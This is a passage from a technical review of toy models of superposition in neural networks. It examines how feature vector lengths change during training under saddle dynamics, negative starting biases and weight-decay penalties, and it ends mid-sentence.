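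Elhage and colleagues don't give the vector lengths at these stages, but a linear network provides a rough idea of them. Assume that each set fires with probability 0.1 and that the values within a set are independent. The pattern common to a set then has about nine times the variance of any difference between its features, so the linear network learns the common pattern first. Once it has, the three vectors of a set point in the same direction, and each has length 1/√3, or about 0.58. In the octahedron, each length is close to 1, so the vectors would grow as well as rotate during the later drops in the loss.

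### Plateaus with six features in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues ran the clearest experiments on lengths, because they had an exact formula for the loss, which gives the critical points near which training slows down. They trained networks with six features and two hidden dimensions on 1,000 samples, each with one active feature. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches, with a batch size of 20, a learning rate of 0.005 and 4,500 epochs (passes through the data), or 225,000 steps.

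Each run started at a square plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. This start was chosen so that training would pass near critical points with a high loss. A second experiment had 400 runs of 5,000 epochs, each starting from weights drawn at random, with a preference for weights that fitted 100 samples well.

In both experiments, the loss settled on plateaus at the values of known critical points. Many of these were squares in which a strongly negative bias keeps one or more of the four outputs off. The two leftover features have either a bias of 1/12, their average value, or a negative bias. The longest sequence that Chen, Lau and colleagues list has three steps:

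| Step | Loss | Lengths | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one output off → full square | 0.153 → 0.104 | One leftover vector grows from 0 to 1, and the switched-off vector shrinks to 0 | The growing feature's bias falls from 1/12 to 0 |
| Full square → pentagon | 0.104 → 0.069 | The other leftover vector grows from 0 to 1.170, and the four in the square from 1 to 1.170 | All five biases move to −0.282 |
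| Pentagon → pentagon with a positive leftover bias | 0.069 → 0.062 | The five main vectors keep their length, and the leftover vector ends at 0 | The leftover bias rises from a negative value to 1/12 |

The lengths and biases are those of the critical points, so a trained network only comes close to them. In the second step, the four vectors of the square get 17% longer while each feature's dimensionality, its share of the plane, falls from ½ to 2/5. Ivanov and colleagues describe tight frames that use all the available dimensions as stable fixed points of the flow, but some runs left the square, which is such a frame.

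The other three sequences repeat the first step of the table. One goes from three switched-off outputs to two and then one, another from three to two, and the last from two to one and then none. In each step, a leftover feature with a positive bias replaces a switched-off feature, and the loss falls by 0.049.

The three sequences ended when no leftover feature had a positive bias, even if one or two outputs of the square were still off. This fits the gradient equations, in which a leftover feature can grow if its bias is positive and there is room, but gets no gradient from its own error if its bias is strongly negative.

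The last step in the table is harder to explain because it raises a negative bias. That bias could have changed only if the leftover vector was long enough to turn its output on for some inputs. None of the individual runs that Chen, Lau and colleagues plot includes this step.

Transitions from one critical point to another were uncommon. Among 30 random seeds, Chen, Lau and colleagues show seven runs with such a transition, three of them from a square to a pentagon.

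### Why some vectors find room to grow

*Saddle-to-saddle dynamics* is a common name for training in which the loss alternates between plateaus and drops. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) explains that gradient descent slows down near a saddle, a critical point from which the loss can still fall in some directions. Gradient descent then escapes along one of these directions and may approach another saddle with a lower loss.

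The step that fills a gap in the square fits this description. The loss doesn't depend on the length of the switched-off vector, so that vector is free to shrink. Once it is gone, the remaining three vectors no longer balance. A leftover feature with a bias of 1/12 wrongly gives a small positive output whenever another feature is active. Pointing its vector into the gap reduces this error for the feature on the opposite side. According to the loss formula, a short vector of length s in that direction lowers H, the loss in units of one lost feature, by about 0.25s + 0.75s². The vector can therefore start growing without the loss first having to rise.

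In a full square, a short leftover vector lowers H by 1.75s² through its own feature, but interference from the square's four features raises H by 2s². The vector also disturbs the square's outputs. It therefore shrinks back to zero, so the full square is a shallow local minimum rather than a saddle.

The loss is lower again once the new vector has a length of about 0.4 and its neighbours have turned aside and acquired negative biases. On one such path, H rises only about 0.015 above its starting value of 1.875. Random batches can probably push some runs over this barrier, and unequal numbers of samples for the six features may lower it. A barrier would also help explain why so few seeds showed a transition.

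A short sixth vector in a pentagon also shrinks back to zero, and it is subject to more interference than a fifth vector in a square. Chen, Lau and colleagues never saw SGD turn a pentagon into a hexagon, although the hexagon has the lower loss. They say this transition may be possible but unlikely at any one step.

In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis found similar limits in 4,000 runs with the same numbers of features and dimensions. Their features were either 0 or 1, so a hexagon of vectors with length √2 and bias −1 reconstructs them exactly when one feature is active at a time. Hexagons gave the lowest loss for very sparse features, but runs that started from a noisy square seldom reached a hexagon in 20,000 epochs. A few extra runs suggested that steps ten times as large would produce hexagons more often. Features that started with a short vector and a strongly negative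 bias generally stayed unused, and Neubauer and Assis think this is the main reason the runs that started from a square had a higher average loss.

They also trained networks on much denser data, starting from the exact hexagon. In one run, the vectors slowly got shorter while all the biases became positive, and the loss took a long time to reach its new level. The lengths can therefore keep changing for a long time without the vectors forming a different polygon.

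### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how closely a network's parameters must match a critical point to keep the loss nearly the same. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the critical point's loss shrinks roughly as ε to the power of this coefficient. In simple cases, the coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which the loss changes.

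The network with six features in two dimensions has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that could affect it. In the hexagon all 17 do, so its coefficient is half that number, 8.5. In a pentagon whose leftover feature has a negative bias, small changes to that feature's two weights and bias have no effect on the loss, which leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7. A pentagon with a positive leftover bias has a coefficient of 8.5, because the loss fixes both that bias and the zero length of the leftover vector. The coefficient is therefore lower when the loss leaves some lengths undetermined.

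Chen, Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient during training and found that it rose whenever the loss dropped to a new plateau. The exact values are less reliable than the order, since some estimates for the squares with several outputs off were negative, which the true coefficient cannot be. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of transformers, the type of network behind language models, into stages based on plateaus in the estimated coefficient.

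The coefficient also predicts which polygon is most common in the Bayesian posterior. This is a probability distribution over weights and biases that favours those that fit the data, combined here with a prior that favours small values. For n samples, a polygon's free energy is approximately

n × loss + coefficient × ln n + constant

The polygon with the lowest free energy takes up most of the posterior. The pentagon has a lower coefficient and the hexagon has a lower loss. The loss matters more as the number of samples, n, grows, so the hexagon is predicted to overtake the pentagon at n = 601. When Chen, Lau and colleagues drew weights and biases from the posterior, this happened between n = 600 and n = 700.

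The vectors' lengths affect this prediction through the constant, which Chen, Lau and colleagues approximate by half the sum of the squared weights and biases. The constant is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, mainly because the hexagon has more and longer vectors. If the constant were the same for both, the predicted switch would be at about 445 samples.

The SGD runs did not go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though they used 1,000 samples, for which the posterior favours the hexagon. The posterior covers all parameter settings, whether or not training can move between them, while SGD has to follow a path from its current weights, and a barrier can block that path. Chen, Lau and colleagues propose that every transition during SGD nevertheless has a counterpart in the posterior. Their calculations support this for most of the observed transitions but are inconclusive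 for two that start from squares with three outputs off.

### What more data does to the lengths

All these experiments use enough data for the network to learn something about each feature. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues varied the number of training examples, T, in a tied network with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was active in one input in a thousand, and they rescaled every input to length 1. They trained the network for 50,000 steps, using the whole dataset at each step, with a small penalty on the weights.

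When the number of training examples, T, was small, the feature vectors formed no clear pattern, but the hidden states of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had memorised the examples instead of learning the features. When T was large, five feature vectors formed a pentagon, and the network barely represented the other 9,995 features.

At the end of training, the feature vectors and hidden states were longest for datasets of around 30 examples. Their lengths fell quickly for medium-sized datasets and levelled off for large ones. Because the comparison is between models trained on different datasets, the peak does not mean that a vector grows and then shrinks within one run.

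Geometry explains why memorising more examples requires longer vectors. Suppose that no two examples share an active feature and that the hidden states have length r. If a feature has the value v in one example, its vector is v times that example's hidden state. Its output before the bias is then r²v for that example and r²v cos(2π/T) for the neighbouring ones. A bias can make the neighbours' outputs zero and leave exactly v for the right example if

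r² (1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1

For T = 5 examples, r is 1.2, and for T = 30 it is 6.8. Each example has about ten active features, with values of about 0.3 after rescaling, so a typical feature vector would have a length of about 2 when T is 30. The formula gives even longer vectors for larger datasets, so it doesn't explain the peak. The weight penalty and the growing number of examples that share features probably stop the increase.

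Adam Jermyn's replication, published with the paper, reproduced the rise and fall but not the exact dataset sizes. The network began to learn features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original. In tests with different firing probabilities, Jermyn found that networks with two hidden dimensions learned features once each had appeared about ten times in the data. Changing the weight penalty did not change this threshold. With more hidden dimensions, the results depended less neatly on the number of appearances. Marius Hobbhahn, in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, used a tenth as many features, each firing ten times as often, and saw the same progression from memorising examples to learning features.

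Jermyn also saw some networks, including one trained on 10,000 examples, learn features briefly and then forget them by the end of training. Repeated examples can also displace features that are frequent enough to be learned. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network represented that example and only four features instead of five.

### Power-law loss curves

In networks with many features, the total loss can fall smoothly even when individual features improve at very different times. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied this with 1,024 features whose frequencies are proportional to i^(−a), where i is the feature's rank. A fixed teacher matrix multiplies each feature by a constant, and a student network learns to reproduce the result.

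Without superposition, the student learns common features first. If all the constants are 1, it has learned about t^(1/a) features by time t, and the rest account for most of the loss. Adding up their contributions gives a loss proportional to

t^(−(a−1)/a)

With a = 1.1, the exponent is about 0.09, so the loss falls very slowly. In one run without superposition, the student had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features by t = 1,000, while the others had hardly changed.

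With superposition, all features improve together, and the loss in the middle of training falls roughly as 1/t. The exponent also stayed near 1 when the researchers varied the teacher's constants. This fast phase ends when the loss approaches a floor set by the width. The researchers' analysis of a linear version suggests why features improve at similar rates, but they have not derived the exponent, and a single common rate would produce an exponential curve rather than 1/t.

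The main experiments provide no evidence about how feature vectors grow, because the columns of W keep a fixed length of 1. The student's output is ReLU(WᵀBWx + b), and training changes only B and b. The gain of feature i is w_iᵀBw_i, so it can rise from zero to its final value without any change in the length of w_i.

In a further experiment, Chen, Chen and colleagues also trained W. The exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for widths of 128, 256 and 512, and the loss, which was of order 0.01, was about 0.001 lower. They report no lengths for these runs, and lengths alone would be hard to interpret, because doubling every vector and dividing B by four leaves the output unchanged.

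### Do the runs match logistic growth?

Logistic growth is continuous, but it can produce a plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop, so this pattern does not show that a feature vector grew discontinuously. If an isolated feature starts at a length of 0.01, its gain stays below 0.1 for about 60% of the time it takes to reach 0.9. The loss hardly changes during this period and then falls quickly.

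The timing of the jumps is harder to reconcile with isolated features. In the runs with six features in two dimensions, vectors grew one after another, and some never grew in 4,500 epochs. All six features fire equally often, so isolated vectors with similar starting lengths would have grown at nearly the same time. From a length of 0.01, each would have reached a gain of ½ after about 100 epochs, or several hundred if the training code averages the error over the six outputs instead of summing it. In these runs, the other vectors and the biases determined which feature could grow next. Logistic growth may still describe how a vector grows once there is room for it, but Chen, Lau and colleagues plot the lengths at only a few moments in each run, too few to test the shape of the curve.

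Smooth loss curves don't settle the question either. The exponent (a − 1)/a for learning without superposition would be the same if every gain followed a logistic curve, with equal starting gains and growth times proportional to 1/p_i. The loss of one large network trained by Guo and colleagues levels off before step 20,000 of 30,000, but they measured the lengths only after training, so it is unknown how the lengths separate into two groups.

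The critical points predict the loss at which a small network pauses, but not how long it stays there. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the change in free energy predicts the time between jumps. Across 60 runs of the toy model, the fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting jumps and downwards with a simpler one, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

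## Experiments that change the starting bias

In the runs by Neubauer and Assis, features that started with a short vector and a strongly negative bias mostly stayed unused. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gave every neuron a strongly negative bias at the start of training and then let the biases rise slowly. Most features ended up with a neuron of their own. This suggests that a threshold can select which weights grow.

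### Thresholds on hidden neurons

Their network has to recover sparse features from a smaller number of dimensions, like the tied autoencoder, but training doesn't choose how the features are written. A fixed random matrix P compresses 512 feature values, f, into 64 numbers, and the network computes an estimate y:

x = Pf

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

Training adjusts the weight matrices L₁ and L₂ and the biases b of 1,024 hidden neurons. Each feature is active with probability ε, usually 1/64, so an input has eight active features on average. The values of active features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

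Here the ReLU acts on hidden neurons, and any feature can contribute to any neuron, whereas in the tied autoencoder the ReLU acts on the outputs, and each bias belongs to one feature. The weight from feature j to neuron i is the inner product of row i of L₁ with column j of P. The columns of P are the feature vectors, and their lengths are fixed. Only each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors can grow. As with an output in the tied autoencoder, a neuron gets no gradient when its ReLU outputs zero, so the bias determines which features can change a neuron's incoming weights.

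Jermyn and colleagues measured each neuron's responses by activating one feature at a time at full strength. They called a neuron monosemantic if its largest response made up more than 99.9% of the sum of its positive responses. A polysemantic neuron responds to several features.

### Higher learning rates and more negative biases

In the first runs, the biases started near zero. All the networks reached the same loss, but those trained at higher learning rates had more monosemantic neurons and a more negative average bias. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four features had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

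Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, found a possible reason in a simpler network. Its input is d noisy numbers, one of which also contains a signal, and it has to output the signal's sign. Its incoming weights are fixed, so training changes only one shared bias and two output weights. For an approximation to early training, they proved that the bias stays within about 1/d² of zero if the learning rate is below 8π/d². Above that rate, the bias becomes clearly negative; at 10π/d², for example, it ends below −0.087.

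The bias falls because large steps make the sum of the output weights overshoot zero and swing back and forth. The gradient lowers the bias whichever side of zero the sum is on, so the bias keeps falling until the neurons' average output is small enough for the swings to die out. Ahn and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a classification loss, whereas Jermyn and colleagues used a squared error and LAMB, a variant of Adam for large batches. It is therefore uncertain whether the same thing happened in Jermyn and colleagues' runs.

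A large learning rate can also change what neurons respond to without changing their biases. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks without biases. The neurons' incoming weights lined up with a few target directions when the learning rate was large, but stayed close to their initial values when it was small. The runs at different learning rates therefore can't show that negative biases make neurons monosemantic.

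### Starting with silent neurons

Jermyn and colleagues tested this by shifting all the starting biases by −1, which is far larger in magnitude than the typical input to a neuron at the start of training. They estimate that input at √ε, or 0.125 when ε is 1/64. At first no neurons fired, so training stalled. To restart it, they applied weight decay to the biases only, which gradually moved them towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched this decay off for the second half of training so that the network would end at a minimum of the original loss.

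With a negative starting bias, networks had many monosemantic neurons even at very low learning rates, and their loss was similar or slightly lower. The negative bias lowered the loss when there were more neurons than features (512), but raised it slightly with 256 to 512 neurons.

Each network with 1,024 neurons also kept exactly 65 neurons with positive biases. These neurons act almost linearly and together add between 0.09 and 0.16 times a feature's value to its output. This is close to the average gain of 0.125 that a purely linear network could achieve by sharing 64 dimensions among 512 equal features (64/512). The neurons with negative biases supply most of the remaining output.

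In further runs, Jermyn and colleagues varied both ε and the average starting bias. When the bias started below about −√ε (−0.25 for ε = 1/16 and −0.06 for ε = 1/256), between 30% and 50% of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The number fell rapidly when the bias started above this threshold. Lowering the starting bias further below the threshold made little difference, presumably because the decay takes every bias through the same range.

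All these runs had 512 features and 64 dimensions, so they don't show how the limit depends on those numbers. If the columns of P have length 1, the standard deviation of a neuron's input is about √(512ε/(3 × 64)), or 0.2 at ε = 1/64. By this estimate, the limit should also move further from zero when there are more features per dimension.

How quickly the biases decay also matters. When features were very rare, the network learned them slowly, and the biases came close to zero before it had learned most of them. Fewer neurons became monosemantic as a result, and slower decay partly reversed this. The same problem arose in a harder task, in which 2,048 neurons had to output the absolute values of signed features. Several networks whose biases started at −1 were still largely polysemantic, and slower decay again helped. These failures suggest that the biases have to be negative while the weights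 are growing, not only at the start.

Jermyn and colleagues also compared a negative starting bias with an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations, a common way to make neurons fire less often. The best penalised network had about as many monosemantic neurons but a higher loss. The penalty changes the loss that training minimises, whereas a negative starting bias only changes which minimum training reaches. According to the paper's text, the penalised runs started with an average bias of zero, but the table of settings lists a shift of −1 for the batch. If the table is right, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two methods.

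### How a threshold could select weights

Each neuron's incoming weights initially point in a random direction in the 64-dimensional space. The cosine between this direction and a column of P is typically about 0.125 in magnitude. The largest of the 512 cosines is about 0.37, so one feature starts with a weight about three times the typical size.

The table below shows how much this lead matters at different biases, assuming that the columns of P and the neuron's incoming weight vector have length 1 and that all other features together contribute Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

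| Bias | Chance of firing when the best-aligned feature is absent | Chance of firing when it has the value 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 2 |
| −0.125 | 27% | 89% | 3 |
| −0.3 | 7% | 64% | 10 |
| −0.6 | 0.13% | 13% | 90 |

With a bias of zero, only about 2% of the inputs that turn the neuron on contain its best-aligned feature, so hundreds of other features also change its weights. That share rises to more than a quarter with a bias of −0.6. As the neuron's bias decays from −1, its first gradients therefore come disproportionately from the few features with the largest weights.

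The threshold also increases the difference in growth between features that do turn the neuron on. Suppose that only one feature is active at a time, the neuron's bias is −0.2, and its outgoing weights are still close to zero. If a feature's incoming weight is a, it turns the neuron on when its value is above r = 0.2/a. The outgoing weight to that feature's output then grows at a rate of

p a(1 − r)²(2 + r)/6

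When two features have incoming weights of 0.25 and 0.22, the first feature's outgoing weight grows 5.3 times as fast as the second's. Without the bias, the ratio would be 1.14. A third feature with an incoming weight of 0.19 never turns the neuron on, so it produces no gradient. Each feature's incoming weight grows in proportion to its outgoing weight, so a small early lead quickly becomes large.

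Once the neuron mainly represents one feature, any other feature that activates it causes a false output. The resulting error lowers the other feature's incoming weight only until that feature no longer crosses the neuron's threshold, so the weight can stop shrinking well before it reaches zero.

In this network, a neuron's weights for rival features can't all be zero, because 512 columns can't all be at right angles to each other in 64 dimensions. Even if a neuron's incoming weights point exactly along its own feature's column, its largest rival weight is about 0.37 times its main weight. To block input from that rival, the neuron needs a threshold above 0.37 times its main weight. This estimate fits Jermyn and colleagues' monosemantic neurons, which began to respond to their own feature at a value of about 0.4 when ε was 1/64. When ε was 1/256, they began to respond at about 0.3, perhaps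 because they had turned slightly away from their strongest rivals.

### What Jermyn and colleagues measured

The experiments are good evidence that the starting bias affects what neurons respond to. Jermyn and colleagues changed the bias directly and saw the effect at different learning rates, with equal and unequal feature frequencies, and when the network had to output a second random compression of the features. They tracked the loss, the average bias and the number of monosemantic neurons during training, and measured every neuron's bias and responses at the end.

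They did not report how individual weights or the lengths of weight vectors changed during training. On size, they observed only that neurons with biases close to zero also had small weights and contributed little to the output. It is therefore an inference that one weight grows while its rivals stay small. A neuron could also come to favour one feature without its incoming weight vector getting longer. For example, if a vector of length 1 turns to align fully with the column it is already closest to, the weight for that feature rises from 0.37 to 1.

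Early leads also can't fully explain which neuron ends up with which feature. If each of the 1,024 neurons had kept the feature it was best aligned with at the start, about 69 of the 512 features would have had no neuron. In the run with the highest learning rate, only four features lacked a monosemantic neuron, and even those had neurons that mostly represented them. Some neurons must therefore have switched to features that would otherwise have had none. That run started with biases near zero, so the calculation still needs to be checked for the negative starting bias.

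A neuron might switch because another neuron has already removed the error for its first feature. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, proved that this can happen in a small nonlinear model. One neuron learns the target, which reduces the error that drives the others, and their contributions vanish. Wang changed the scale of the initial weights, not the bias, so the result is evidence for competition between neurons but not for the role of the threshold.

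Other studies support the idea that early leads matter. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) shows that in a wide enough network, some neurons start out slightly more correlated with one feature than is usual, and its proof follows these neurons through training. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) measures the lengths of incoming weight vectors in networks that start with extremely small weights. The lengths grow exponentially, and one neuron's vector becomes large while the others are still tiny. That experiment used small starting weights rather than negative biases, so a lead can grow without a threshold.

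An early lead can also cause two features to share one neuron. Shi and colleagues describe models in which this happens by chance and persists through training, even though every feature could have had its own direction.

### Neurons that stay silent

Starting with a negative bias can leave neurons permanently silent. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, this happened only at the highest learning rate, 0.03, where some neurons ended with large negative biases and rarely fired even when several features were active. Bias decay could have revived them in the first half of training. After that, nothing changes the bias of a neuron that is silent on every input. The GeLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, lets some gradient through at most negative inputs. With the GeLU, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply for starting biases near −1, so the starting bias had to be chosen more carefully.

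The risk also depends on the inputs. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) defines the offset as the distance of the average input from zero, divided by the spread of the inputs. When the offset is large, all the inputs usually fall on one side of a randomly placed threshold, so the neuron is either always on or always off. In networks trained to play the video game Pong, subtracting the average screen raised the number of neurons still working at the end of training from 3–6 out of 64 to 59–63.

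The inputs used by Jermyn and colleagues have an offset of only about 0.11 if the columns of P are random and equally long. Norton reports an offset of 0.904 for hidden states of the language model GPT-2 and a median offset of 27.54 for the Pong networks. Shifting every bias by −1 could therefore leave many more neurons inactive in other settings.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same dependence in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the offset had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of neurons that the ReLU silenced at the start. These neurons recover only as a trained bias slowly compensates for the average input.

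### Later work on thresholds

The closest later work, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), replaces bias decay with direct control of how often neurons fire. The biases of its sparse autoencoders start at zero and stay between −1 and 0. Every 50 steps, the method lowers the bias of each neuron that fires more often than a target and raises the bias of neurons that almost never fire. Silent neurons can therefore recover throughout training, without a decay rate that has to match the difficulty of the task.

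In a version with a fixed negative bias, a wide enough network provably learns every feature, provided that all features appear often and strongly enough. The proof relies on each feature having an early lead in some neuron that starts out well aligned with it. The threshold also determines which features a neuron can learn. In the theory, a feature with frequency f suits neurons that fire more often than f but less often than roughly √f. For f = 0.0001, these neurons fire on between 0.01% and roughly 1% of inputs.

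This is good evidence that thresholds select features, but not evidence about length. The proof rescales each neuron's weight vector to a fixed length, and the experiments measure only how well its direction matches a feature. Guo and colleagues measured lengths alongside trained biases in the tied autoencoder, but all their biases started at zero. No published study appears to vary the starting bias and report how the lengths of weight vectors change.

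The tied autoencoder would suit such a test. If all biases started at −1 and decayed towards zero, an isolated vector of length 0.5, whose gain is 0.25, would start to grow when its bias reached −0.25. One of length 0.4 would start later, at −0.16. If the decay were slow enough, the longer vector could reach nearly its full length before the shorter one began to grow. If the two overlapped, the shorter one might then be unable to grow.

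## Experiments that penalise length

A threshold affects which vectors start to grow, whereas a penalty on the weights acts directly on their lengths at every training step, whether or not the input contains the feature. This puts rare features at a disadvantage, because the error that lengthens their vectors arises only when they fire.

### One feature with a penalty

Take a single feature with its bias fixed at zero, and add (γ/2)s² to half the squared error. This is an L2 penalty, and γ sets its strength. The average loss is

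(p/6)(1 − s²)² + (γ/2)s²

and the growth equation for the gain u = s² becomes

du/dt = (4p/3) u(1 − u) − 2γu

The first term is proportional to p, but the penalty term isn't. The two balance at

u = 1 − 3γ/(2p)

If p is below 3γ/2, the penalty is stronger at every length, and the vector shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.01, this cut-off is p = 0.015, and the gain is 0.85 at p = 0.1 but only 0.25 at p = 0.02. The starting length does not affect the outcome. Training the bias as well raises the cut-off only slightly, to about 0.0152.

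The penalty also slows growth. At p = 0.02, a short vector's gain grows at a quarter of its rate without the penalty, so a feature close to the cut-off can look unrepresented for a long time.

A feature just above the cut-off keeps a very short vector, so for isolated features this penalty doesn't produce two separate groups of lengths. For example, if the i-th most frequent feature fires with probability proportional to 1/i, the gain falls linearly with i until it reaches zero.

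Features that share dimensions lose their vectors at weaker penalties than isolated features do. For five features in two dimensions, with one feature active at a time, the exact loss formula implies that a square that leaves out the fifth feature becomes better than the regular pentagon at a γ of about 0.024. An isolated feature that fires equally often (p = 0.2) would keep its vector until γ reached about 0.11. The fifth vector helps less than an isolated one because it also causes errors in the outputs of its neighbours.

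### How AdamW changes the cut-off

AdamW, a common variant of Adam, doesn't add the penalty to the loss. It shortens the weights in a separate step, called weight decay, which subtracts ηγ times each weight, where η is the learning rate. Adam divides the gradient of the loss by its typical size, q, but the decay step skips this division. The weights stop changing when the average gradient divided by q balances γ times the weight. If q is the same for all weights in a vector, the decay acts like an ordinary penalty of strength γq, and the gain is

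u = 1 − 3γq/(2p)

The result depends on what determines q. If a feature has no interference and appears in nearly every batch, its gradient shrinks in proportion to its remaining error, so q shrinks too and the decay hardly shortens the vector. In a crowded network, other features add noise to the gradient even when the average gradient is close to zero. If most of this noise comes from inputs that contain the feature, q is proportional to √(p/B), where B is the batch size, and the loss of gain is proportional to 1/√p instead of 1/p.

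The following table compares the two kinds of penalty, with the AdamW decay chosen to give the same gain at p = 0.1. It leaves out the average effect of interference on the lengths.

| Firing probability | Gain with an ordinary penalty | Gain with AdamW in a noisy network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

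By this estimate, the cut-off falls from 0.015 to about 0.002. It is proportional to γ²/B, so doubling the decay quadruples it and doubling the batch size halves it. A decay value from an AdamW run therefore can't be used directly in the formula for an ordinary penalty.

### Weight decay as a control on superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control how many features the tied autoencoder represented. Their inputs had one active feature on average, with values between 0 and 2. In most of the small networks, the firing probability of the i-th feature was proportional to i^(−α), with 17 values of α from 0 (all features equally common) to 2. In the large networks, the firing probabilities fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. They trained the small networks for 20,000 steps on batches of 2,048 new inputs.

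A positive γ gives ordinary AdamW decay. A negative γ doesn't simply reverse it, because that would make vectors grow without limit. Instead, the extra step changes each length by

η|γ|(1 − s_i)

and leaves the direction alone. Vectors shorter than 1 get longer, and vectors longer than 1 get shorter. This is the same as gradient descent on a penalty proportional to (s_i − 1)².

Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than ½:

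| Networks | Features n | Dimensions m | Decay γ | Fraction of features represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,240 | 8 to 1,024 | −1 | 1 |
| Large | 10,240 | 8 to 1,024 | 0.1 | Close to m/n, or about 0.1% to 10% |
| Small | 1,000 | 10 to 100 | Five values from −1 to −0.11 | Close to 1 |
| Small | 1,000 | 10 to 100 | Five values from 0.11 to 1 | Falls towards m/n, or 1% to 10%, as γ rises |

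With positive decay, the lengths formed two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, and common features were more likely to have lengths near 1. Decay had a similar effect on the number of represented features across values of α. The networks came closest to giving the m most common features one dimension each when γ was about 0.5. Weaker decay could leave some superposition. When γ was about 1, networks with α above 1 sometimes represented fewer than m features, so the decay removed vectors that the networks had room for.

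An ordinary penalty would give isolated features many intermediate lengths, but AdamW can explain the two clusters. When the represented features are at right angles to one another, they interfere little, so their gradients have little noise and the decay leaves their lengths close to 1. The decay shrinks any vector that the loss doesn't support almost to zero. In the small networks, the learning rates of all the steps add up to about 100, so even a decay of 0.11 would shrink a vector with no gradient by a factor of about 60,000.

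Removing these features increases the reconstruction error. When Liu and colleagues compared networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower error. With positive decay, the error was close to 4/3 times the summed firing probabilities of the unrepresented features, which is the error a network would have if it reproduced all the other features perfectly. For 1,000 features with α = 1, a network that represents only the 100 most common ones has about 31% of the error of a network that represents none. With negative decay, the error in the large networks fell roughly as 1/m for all three frequency distributions.

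These experiments are good evidence that a penalty can determine which features keep their vectors. They are weaker evidence about what the reconstruction loss would do without one. The ten decay values for the small networks are equally spaced from −1 to 1, so none is zero. For equally common features, Guo and colleagues' formula gives a critical width of only about 7 dimensions here. The formula assumes more active features, but its result suggests that the small networks with α = 0 would have represented every feature without decay.

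Under negative decay, a length above ½ is also weak evidence that the network can recover a feature, because the extra step would bring even a vector with no gradient close to length 1 by the end of training. Some rare features had vectors that were almost parallel or opposite to one another, with a mean squared cosine near 1. If two such vectors point the same way, the hidden state hardly distinguishes their features, however long the vectors are.

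### Whether common features have longer vectors

With positive decay, common features have longer vectors on average because many rare features have vectors with almost no length. Guo and colleagues found that more common features have slightly shorter vectors, but they compared only features that the network represents. Both patterns can therefore occur in one network.

This explanation doesn't cover the runs with negative decay. Nearly all vectors in those runs are long, but the common features have lengths above 1 and the rare ones slightly below 1. The number of vectors longer than 1 is around m²/2, up to the total number of features. This is about 50 of the 1,000 features at m = 10 and nearly all of them at m = 100.

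The pull towards length 1 may be one reason for the reversed order. Without it, some rare features with large overlaps might have very short vectors, because the interference from longer ones would outweigh the benefit of representing those features. The pull could hold these vectors just below 1, leaving only a small difference in length between represented and unrepresented features. The networks also differ in how unequal the frequencies are. Guo and colleagues measured the trend at an exponent of 0.2, while Liu and colleagues used exponents up to 2. Repeating the small-network experiments with γ = 0 would help to separate these explanations.

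### L1 penalties and the direction of a vector

An L2 penalty depends only on a vector's length. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of its coordinates, so it depends on direction too. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, but the absolute values of their coordinates add up to 1 and 1.4 respectively.

For a feature vector (0.8, 0.6), an L2 penalty pulls the two coordinates towards zero in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so the vector gets shorter without turning. An L1 penalty of strength λ pulls both coordinates towards zero with the same force, λ. The combined force has a component of 1.4λ that shortens the vector and a component of 0.2λ that turns it towards the nearer axis.

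*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2023) and a research post from the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, examine what this turning does during training. The model in the post is a tied autoencoder without biases. It has at least as many hidden neurons as features (m ≥ n), so features don't have to share neurons. Every input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1, so when feature i is active, the hidden neurons' activations are the coordinates of w_i. The L1 penalty applies to these activations.

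Leaving out a factor of 4, which only rescales time and λ, each vector follows

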